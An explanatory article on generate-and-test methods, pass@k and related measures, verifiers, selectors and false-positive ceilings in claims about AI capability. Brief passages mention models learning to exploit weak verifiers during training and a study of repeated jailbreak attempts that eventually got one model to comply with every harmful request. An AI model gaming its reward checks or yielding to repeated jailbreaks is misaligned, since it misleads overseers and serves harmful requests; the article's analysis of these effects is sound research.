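# Oracle verifiers, pass@k and generate-and-test in claims about AI capability

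## How generating many answers and testing them works

Generate-and-test is a method of solving problems in which one part of a system, the generator, produces possible solutions and another part checks them and keeps those that pass. In current AI systems the generator is usually a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Its output differs from run to run because it picks each word partly at random. Each proposed solution is called a candidate, or sample, and anything that accepts or rejects a candidate is a verifier. With enough attempts and a good verifier, the system can be right most of the time even if most candidates are wrong. This method produced several of the best-known AI results in programming and mathematics, and people disagree about how to divide the credit for them between the model and the verifier.

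### One function, a hundred attempts

Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. For the list 9, 9, 4 the right answer is 4, because the two nines count once. She gives a model this description and writes three unit tests. A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. Her tests say that 3, 1, 2 should give 2, that 10, 40, 20, 30 should give 30, and that 5, 9 should give 5. The model then writes a hundred separate functions. (The counts below are invented.)

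Twenty of the hundred candidates are correct. Most of the other eighty crash or return the wrong number, and the tests reject them. But twelve wrong candidates pass by sorting the list and returning the second-to-last entry. This works on all three test lists because none of them repeats its largest number, but it fails on 9, 9, 4. These twelve are false positives, wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. Two correct functions are false negatives, rejected because they print "2.0" where the test expects the text "2". So thirty candidates pass, eighteen of them right and twelve wrong.

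She can submit only one candidate, and her tests give her no way to choose among the thirty. She needs a selector, a rule for picking which candidates to submit when no better check is available. If she picks one of the thirty at random, her submission has an 18 in 30, or 60%, chance of being correct, compared with 20% for the model on its own. This gain required a hundred generations and three hundred test runs, but no change to the model.

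With an oracle verifier, which never accepts a wrong candidate, the programmer's chance of getting a correct function would have been 100%, provided it accepted at least one of the twenty correct functions. People also use the term for a ground-truth answer used to check candidates, such as an answer key. Her three tests are an imperfect verifier, one that sometimes accepts wrong candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that after a false negative, when the verifier rejects a correct candidate, the system can keep sampling until another correct one passes. More sampling doesn't fix false positives, the wrong candidates that pass. If the programmer drew a thousand functions, about three hundred would pass, about 120 of those would be wrong, and her chance would still be 60%. The paper also distinguishes verification from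 ranking. A verifier judges each candidate by itself and may reject them all, while a ranker picks the best candidate in the batch, even if they are all bad.

### Four ways to score the same model

Researchers describe such a system with four measures, each of which has a different value in the example. Each measure is a probability for a single problem, and researchers average it over all the problems in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems.

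| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single sample is correct | 20% |
| pass@k | at least one of k samples is correct | 49% for k = 3, 100% for k = 100 |
| n@k | at least one of n submissions, chosen from k samples, is correct | 60% for 1@100, 95% for 3@100 |
| pass^k | all of k attempts are correct | under 1% for k = 3 |

The standard way of estimating pass@k, which many papers also call coverage, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) added n@k, in which a system generates k samples and submits at most n of them, for a system that entered programming contests, which penalize wrong submissions. The system may use any method to filter its samples that relies only on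 information a human contestant would have. When n equals k, the system can submit every sample, so pass@k is the upper limit of n@k.

The last measure, pass^k, measures reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for agents, models that act through software tools, and tried it on simulated customer service. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but only about 25% in all of eight trials. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. The gap has not closed for every newer model. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks, and in all three attempts on 31.2%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra scored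 the same on both measures because it solved every task either every time or not at all.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k hold when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. The hundred functions meet this condition because a bad function does not affect the next. The condition does not hold for an agent that has already cancelled the wrong flight, unless somebody can reset the environment to its earlier state so that the failure wastes only time and computing.

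### Choosing, training and scoring

A verifier can stand in three places, and a claim about one of them often slides into a claim about another.

In the example, testing helps to choose the answer. This requires a check that works on the user's own problem and is available when she needs the answer.

A verifier can also reward the model during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, an automatic verifier marks the attempts, and the training procedure makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier is needed only for the training problems. Kim makes this distinction in *rethinking verifiability*, contrasting a coding task that comes with its own tests with a collection of competition problems for which the trainers hold the answers. After training, the model keeps what it learned, including bad habits, even if the verifier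 is removed. If the programmer's three tests determined the rewards, the twelve functions that ignore repeated numbers would get the same reward as the eighteen correct ones that passed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on such feedback may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

Finally, a verifier can score a benchmark, which measures the model without helping it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, which covers 507 business tasks with twenty trials each, counts a trial as a success only if the final database matches the expected one exactly, with no incorrect extra changes. Using the same weak check to filter answers and grade them hides the check's errors. If the three tests both filtered the hundred functions and graded the submission, the system would score 100% even though 40% of the accepted functions are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues avoided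 this by filtering with a benchmark's original tests and grading with a larger set, which revealed errors that they note would otherwise have been invisible.

Pass@k scoring involves a subtler form of the same mixture. It counts a problem as solved when any of k samples is right, and the benchmark's scorer finds the right one with hidden tests or an answer key. Chen and colleagues write that the measure can be read as picking the best sample with "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". On 164 short programming problems, one of their models solved 37.7% with one sample. When it generated 100 samples and submitted the one to which it had assigned the highest average probability per token (roughly, per word), it solved 44.5%. Using the unit tests to pick the sample instead raised the figure to 77.5%. A user of an autocomplete tool, who has no tests and wants a single suggestion,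 cannot get this last result.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be much larger when answers can't be checked by running a program. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematical word problems. For 98.44% of the problems, at least one sample had the right final answer. The best of the common selection methods that don't use the answer key picked a right answer for only 41.41%. For more than half the problems, then, the samples included a right answer that this method failed to select. With unlimited samples, the coverage score would not measure the generator at all, because any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage, as Brown and colleagues observe.

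None of this makes pass@k a dishonest number. For a user who really has the check, it is close to what she will get.

### Stronger and weaker verifiers

Some kinds of check accept wrong candidates more often than others. The strongest in common use is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by its rules. It is close to a true oracle, but it checks only the proof of the formal statement, which is the version of the theorem that someone has written in its language.

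Exhaustive hidden tests are the next most reliable check. They run a program on many inputs, including awkward ones, and the program's writer could not tailor it to them. Incorrect programs can still pass a large number of tests. Li and colleagues report false positive rates of 30 to 60% in existing collections of contest problems, and 4% in their own collection after they generated more tests. A few example tests, like the programmer's three, are less reliable still.

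A model acting as judge ranks below these. It reads a candidate and gives a verdict, and it can do this for almost anything, including an essay or a travel plan. But it often judges without running anything, and it may miss the same kinds of errors as the generator.

The real-world outcome, such as whether a bridge stands, is the most accurate test of a solution, but it ranks last here because it is usually the least practical one for generate-and-test. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be graded by degree. Wei's example of the opposite is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes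 years.

A task's place in the ranking can change. Wei stresses that people can do the work of checking in advance by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, after which checking each candidate takes almost no effort. The programmer could have moved her task up a rank by adding a fourth test containing 9, 9, 4.

### The skeptical argument and the opposing view

Whether an impressive result says anything about dangerous abilities depends partly on this machinery. The skeptical argument runs as follows.

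1. The impressive results of AI systems, above all in mathematics and programming, depended on cheap and reliable verifiers.
2. Dangerous tasks lack such verifiers.
3. Therefore the impressive results do not show that AI systems can carry out dangerous tasks.

Several writers with different targets have supported the first premise. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (December 2024) expected extra computing while a model answers to help mainly where answers are clearly right or wrong, and saw little reason for it to help with writing or translation. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) noted that every company was demonstrating its new systems on mathematics and code, probably because those fields yield large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that the method would cope with the open-ended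 world. After OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, called such theorems the best possible case, because mathematicians had examined the statement for decades and Lean could check the proof. Elsewhere, he argues, the best substitute is human review, which is slow and can be fooled by bad work. He is disputing claims about automating office work rather than claims about danger.

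Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He tries to temper both the hope that AI will cure all diseases and the fear that it will destroy the world. AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, he writes, because they offer plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond, and being ahead in thinking does not provide an army or a power grid. The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that the results are not evidence of dangerous ability, which leaves open whether the ability exists.

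The opposing view, in the same form:

1. Training against verifiers improves the generator itself, and some of the improvement carries over to tasks that have no verifier.
2. Some dangerous tasks do have cheap verifiers, and people can build checks for others in advance.
3. Therefore the impressive results are evidence that AI systems can carry out at least some dangerous tasks.

Computer intrusion is the usual example for the second premise, since an attempt to break into a test machine either works or fails. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, along with restructuring whole programs, among the things the best models now do well. Despite his doubts, Kruer also names security research and mathematics as fields where wide searches have produced headline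 results. For tasks that lack a check today, the opposing side can use Wei's point about preparing one beforehand, though his essay is not about danger.

The first premise has less support. Karpathy says in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task when the environment can be reset, allows many attempts and rewards them automatically. Ability at other tasks has to come from generalization, which he qualifies with "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation. He expects those tasks to lag, including creative and strategic work.

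## How the chance of success grows with the number of samples

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p each time it tries, and the tries are independent. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When a single sample has a p = 1% chance of being correct, 100 samples include a correct one 63% of the time, and 500 samples do so 99.3% of the time. Each further sample multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 0.99, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. When p is small, about 1/p samples give a 63% chance of success, and about five times as many make success nearly certain. If p is ten times smaller, reaching the same chance of success therefore takes about ten times as many samples.

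That applies to a single problem whose p is known. But researchers don't know p, and a benchmark averages over problems whose success rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one success. The result is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and calculated

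1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them consist entirely of wrong samples. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533.

Putting the observed success rate of 2/10 straight into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. For example, if a problem has p = 50%, the true pass@2 is 75%. Suppose we estimate it from only two samples. Both fail a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0%. One succeeds half the time, which gives 75%, and both succeed the remaining quarter of the time, which gives 100%. These estimates average 62.5%. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, which average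 to the correct 75%.

The shortcut underestimates the chance of success on average because the failure curve bends. When the observed success rate is too low, it raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that this bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples can report a better score for the same model. Chen and colleagues' estimator avoids the bias by averaging over groups of k samples. Each group is a set of k independent tries, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over many groups leaves that probability unchanged.

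The value of n still affects how noisy the estimate is, and n varies between evaluations. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a programming benchmark, notes that the evaluation of the StarCoder model used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models reached through a company's interface. Scores also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. A pass@1 and a pass@100 reported together may therefore come from the same model at different temperatures.

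### Why the average over many problems rises more slowly

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 46.8% for ten samples. If each sample had had a 28.8% chance of solving any given problem, ten samples would have solved about 97% of them.

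The shortfall arises because the problems vary in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three of them, on which the model's success rates per sample were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. The other values in this table come from applying the first formula to those rates.

| Success rate per sample | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
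| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

By k = 100 the first two problems are almost certain to be solved, and any further rise in the average has to come from the third. The hardest problems limit coverage on a real benchmark in the same way. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates this effect for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 mathematical word problems mentioned earlier. The model's average success rate was 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten samples if all the problems were equally hard. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

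### Where the power law comes from

For many models and tasks, the failure rate on a whole benchmark falls only as a power law, a fixed power of k, even though it falls exponentially on each problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to how the success rates are spread over the problems.

Suppose the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). A small value of a means that many problems have success rates close to zero. The share of problems still unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the curve by (1 − p)^k only changes b into b + k, so the average works out exactly:

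unsolved share = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The first bracket does not depend on k, and the second approaches k^(−a) as k grows, so the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−a) for large k.

If a and b are both 1, every success rate is equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine samples leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 leave 1%. If a is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

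After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the share of such problems shrinks as (1/k)^a. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution with the same shape near zero produces the same power law, and that under mild conditions the power law requires that shape.

They tested this on data from *Large Language Monkeys*, using Pythia, a family of small open models. They fitted the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly equal to the share of problems left unsolved once most are solved. On 128 mathematical problems, the exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. If those fits hold, raising the share of solved problems from 25% to 50% would take about 36 times as many samples for the smallest model and between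 six and seven times as many for the largest.

The power-law pattern breaks when no problem has a near-zero chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it is supposed to refuse. Success over 159 requests followed a power law for most of the models they tested. It rose faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct, because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average.

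### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

Much of this work rests on experiments from 2024, using models that are now old. In "Large Language Monkeys", Brown and colleagues tested how much a model could achieve through repetition alone, with each attempt using nothing from the others. The title refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually produce any given text.

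"Large Language Monkeys" tested repeated sampling on five sets of tasks. Two contain mathematical word problems, the easier GSM8K and the harder MATH, with 128 problems from each. The third has 130 problems stated in Lean, and the fourth comes from programming contests. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each generated 10,000 samples per problem on these four sets. The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, which a model must resolve by editing the project's code. On this set, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct used a set of software tools and was limited to 250 attempts per issue, since each attempt involved a long exchange between model and tools.

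Coverage rose with the number of samples on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%, but the comparison favors repeated sampling because the benchmark's own tests picked out a successful attempt among the 250.

Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems, and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the Pythia models solved any contest problems in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

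Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models used the same software tools. With the same amount of compute, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on three of four tasks, but the larger one almost always did better on the fourth, the contest problems.

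On MATH, the gap between coverage and selection was already large at 100 samples and grew with more samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% by more than 15 percentage points. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the most common answer, selecting the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and combining the two. None of these methods improved by as much as one point over the same range. The extra samples added correct answers that were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model did not reliably recognize them.

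### Hard problems, shared errors and lucky guesses

A coverage curve is least informative about the problems that matter most at large k. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could be one in a million or zero. A million samples would give a 63% chance of success if the rate is one in a million, but no amount of sampling would help if it is zero. The Beta distribution assumes that no problem is strictly impossible, so it predicts that coverage will eventually approach 100%. If a tenth of the problems are impossible for the model, the curve will level off at 90%, and a curve fitted only to data from before that point won't show this.

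Schaeffer and colleagues found a better way to extrapolate coverage than drawing a line through the measured values. They first fit the distribution of success rates, treating all the problems whose rates are too small to measure as one group of known size. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of the error from drawing a line. It still requires guessing how success rates are distributed within that group.

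More samples may also fail to help when they share an error. Suppose a problem contains an ambiguous sentence, and there is a 50% chance that the model misreads it in every sample and always fails. If the model reads it correctly, each sample has a 20% chance of success. The overall chance that a single sample is right is then 10%. Fifty independent samples with that chance would include a correct answer 99.5% of the time, but here fifty samples do so only about half the time, because a misreading affects all of them.

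Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems where the first one fails. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems, so the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

Guessing, by contrast, makes coverage look too good. Some mathematics contests require a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each try and a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Working programs and valid Lean proofs are much harder to produce by chance, so guessing inflates coverage less on those tasks.

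Brown and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that the smaller Llama model gave to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. For problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its samples, where guesses should be most common, 11 of 15 solutions were valid and one was not. The other three were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key. This is fair evidence that the model wasn't guessing on GSM8K, the easier set. They did not grade the reasoning of the Pythia model that reached 57% on MATH, so that model may still have been guessing.

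### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k rises with every additional attempt, while pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, falls. A model with a 70% success rate on a task has a pass@8 above 99.9%, since eight failures in a row are very unlikely. Its pass^8 is 0.7^8, or about 6%. Pass@8 is the relevant measure when a user can discard failures and keep one success, but a company that needs the same task done correctly for eight customers in a row depends on pass^8.

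The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass@8 or pass^8, and the two are closer together when success rates differ between tasks. Suppose the 70% is an average, with half the tasks succeeding every time and the other half 40% of the time. Pass@8 then drops slightly, to 99.2%, but pass^8 rises to 50%, because half the tasks always succeed.

### What a claim must state

A statement such as "the model solved 56% of the issues" could describe very different systems. To interpret it, a reader needs at least five facts, which the table gives for the SWE-bench Lite result. The cost is calculated from the price per attempt that Brown and colleagues list.

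| Fact | Why it matters | The 56% on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| k | The same model scored 15.9% with one attempt | 250 attempts per issue |
| Selector | Without one, somebody else has to find the right sample | None; any passing attempt counted |
| Verifier | A weak one also counts wrong candidates | The project's unit tests |
| Cost | A cheap model used often may cost less than an expensive one used once | About $1.80 per issue |
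| Problems attempted | A count of successes needs a total | All 300 issues |

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes training that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. The verifier matters more as k grows, because false positives limit how often a submitted answer is right, however many samples the system draws.

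When the problems are famous, it is easy to leave out how many were attempted. Ten solutions to open questions are stronger evidence of a model's ability if it tried twelve questions than if it tried a thousand. The budget for each problem should be reported too. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, had two different counts of solved problems for its FrontierMath Erdős set, one under a fixed budget per problem and one over all attempts. Only the fixed budget gives every problem the same allowance, so that another model can be given the same test. The total over all attempts counts the problems solved at least once, and it can keep rising as more attempts are made.

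## Choosing among the samples when no oracle is available

A user without an answer key needs a selector to choose among the samples. Common selectors require different information and fail on different problems.

### Five common selectors

The simplest method is majority vote, or self-consistency, which submits the most common final answer. It requires no second model, but the answers must be short enough to match exactly, as numbers do. With more samples, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand samples will almost never be right. A right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but those are the difficult cases, so *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from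 Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports them separately.

Best-of-n submits the candidate that a reward model scores highest. It works on any kind of text and, if the scores are good, can pick out a correct answer that occurs only once. The quality of the scores depends on the subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. Picking the top score gave the right answer on 86 to 93% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Filtering the samples with a single call to a judge raised the GPQA result to 46 to 49%.

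Scores can also weight the votes, so that the answer whose samples have the highest total score wins. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that such methods work only on finished samples and can't help when the generator rarely produces a correct one. Beam search uses the scores earlier, keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step of reasoning. This can steer the generator towards solutions it would otherwise seldom reach, but it also applies the scorer's errors again at every step, and all the surviving solutions may share one highly rated mistake. Fadeeva and colleagues instead accept each proposed step with a probability that depends on its scores, then let the completed solutions vote. On average, this was more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

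A model acting as judge returns a verdict instead of a score, so it can reject every sample. It fails when a wrong answer looks plausible.

For programming tasks, the generator can write its own tests. It produces inputs and expected outputs from the task description, and the system runs every candidate program on them. If an expected output is wrong, the test rejects correct programs. The tests may also omit awkward cases, and a model that failed to handle repeated numbers in a function may well leave them out of the tests too.

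Grouping programs by behavior requires inputs but no expected outputs. The system runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups programs with identical results, and submits a program from the largest group. This is a majority vote for programs, since two correct programs may look different but should return the same results. On the list 9, 9, 4, eighteen of the thirty functions that passed the programmer's tests return 4, the correct answer, and the other twelve return 9, so the method chooses a correct function without being given the expected output. If eighteen had returned 9 and twelve had returned 4, it would have chosen a wrong one. AlphaCode used a version of this method. CodeT, from 2022, also has the model write tests, and it favors large groups of programs that pass many of those tests.

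### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, a wrong sample passes the check with probability f, and every correct sample passes. Then a share p of all samples is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not depend on k, the number of samples, so drawing more samples does not raise the ceiling.

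Suppose a check accepts every correct sample and 1% of wrong ones. If p is 1%, 10,000 samples contain about 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones, of which about 99 pass, so an accepted answer is right about 50% of the time. If p is 0.1%, about 10 samples are correct and about 100 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time.

Iyengar gives the exact result for a limited number of samples when the system picks at random among those that pass. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of samples that pass. With p and f both at 1%, this is 43% for 100 samples and 50% for 500, compared with 63% and 99.3% for an oracle. If the check also rejects some correct samples, the ceiling falls further, because correct answers make up a smaller share of the samples that pass.

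The problem is worst for weak generators because they produce many wrong samples for every correct one. The table shows how the ceiling falls with p, and how rarely the check can accept a wrong sample for nine out of ten accepted answers to be right.

| Chance that a sample is correct (p) | Ceiling when f = 1% | Largest f that allows 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.11% |
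| 0.1% | 9% | 0.011% |

Drawing thousands of samples is mainly useful when p is very small, which is also when the check has to be strictest.

### Weak models and short test lists

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on programs written for two benchmarks. HumanEval is the set of 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, and MBPP is a set of simple Python tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original unit tests as the verifier, then graded the programs that passed with the much longer test lists of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and their models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

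The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs failed the longer tests, and the relation was nearly linear across model families. For many of the models, the ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with one sample, so they could not have matched it with any number of samples. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The researchers also read ten of the false positives. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Others mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

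Using a buggy program can do harm, while rejecting every sample only leaves the task undone. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and treated computing as free. The best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. With low penalties, though, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

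The ceiling for a single task does not depend on k, but the number of attempts still matters on a benchmark, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Easy tasks produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per sample, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter of the wrong programs pass the tests. The following table is calculated from those values.

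| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

If a false positive costs as much as a correct program is worth, the third attempt already loses more than it gains on average.

The study has limits, several of which Stroebl and colleagues state. It covers only programming, and it uses tests written by people. Users seldom have such tests and would have to rely on automatically generated ones, which may also reject correct programs. The right penalty for returning a wrong program depends on the application. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific ceilings are out of date, but the formula behind them still holds.

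Later work shows that the conclusion about weaker models depends on how weak they are. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, used the same division between original and longer tests on these two benchmarks. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model eight attempts and the 32-billion-parameter version one. The smaller model scored 77.8% on MBPP+ and 89.4% on HumanEval+, compared with 77.9% and 85.1% for the larger model. This is compatible with the ceiling, which prevents the smaller model from catching up only if its accepted programs are right less often than the larger model's single attempts. The smaller model was already good at these tasks, and even a compressed version of it solved 80% of HumanEval+ with one attempt.

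Iyengar finds that f depends on the generator as well as the tests. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models have more errors among their accepted programs, because the stronger model also has a higher p. If p is 5% for the weak model and 85% for the strong one, for instance, these values of f give ceilings of 78% and 95%.

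The error rate of a check has to be measured again for each new generator. If the check is a reward model, resetting its score threshold for each generator can partly correct for the change, but a fixed list of tests has no threshold to reset. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

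### Where the selection goes wrong

Galanti and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why a system submits a wrong program. The system may not have generated a correct candidate, the tests may have given the same results for correct and wrong candidates, or the selector may have made poor use of results that did differ between them.

They record which tests each candidate passes to tell these causes apart. No rule based only on test results can separate two candidates that pass and fail the same tests. The programmer's thirty accepted functions, both right and wrong, all have the same results on her three tests.

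Using the compressed 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared tests written by the model with tests that came with the benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, and BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use many software libraries. In every case, the researchers used separate tests to determine whether the submitted program was correct.

| Benchmark | One attempt | 50 attempts, model's own tests | 50 attempts, benchmark's tests |
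|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark, but on BigCodeBench they gave only a third of the improvement that the benchmark's tests did. Even with 500 attempts, many correct and wrong programs on BigCodeBench had identical results on the model's tests, so a better selector would not have been enough. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct candidate after 500 attempts, and no tests could have helped with those. Across the benchmarks, the best possible use of the existing test results would have added 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points.

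### Asking the judge again

A language model acting as judge may give a different verdict each time. Taking the majority verdict from several calls, or from several judges, works if their errors are independent, but it makes whichever verdict is already more common even more likely. With nine independent calls, the majority accepts a particular wrong answer about 5% of the time if each call accepts it 25% of the time, but about 95% of the time if each call accepts it 75% of the time.

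More calls also make the majority accept correct answers more often, so the ceiling can move either way. Iyengar proves that it falls exactly when the extra calls raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. He tested this on verdicts from eight language models. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, but barely changed the share of problems solved. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points.

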